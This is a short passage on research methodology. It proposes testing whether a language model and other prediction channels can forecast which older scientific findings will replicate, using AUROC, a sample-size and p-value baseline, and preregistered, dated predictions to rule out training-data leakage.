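Replications allow a more direct test. The researcher collects 100 older findings that the model may have been trained on, each with a large replication reported after the model's release. Recalling the original results doesn't reveal the answers, because the task is to predict whether those results will replicate. Each channel ranks the findings by the probability that the replication will agree with the original. If half the replications agree, the AUROC of a useless channel would have a standard error of about 0.06. A ranking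 based only on the original studies' sample sizes and p-values would be a strong baseline that requires no language model.

The researcher should fix the analysis before running the final test, and run it only once. Even better, the researcher could use registered studies that are still in progress, publish dated predictions from all four channels, and wait for the results. This could take a year or more, but no channel could have had access to the results when the predictions were published.
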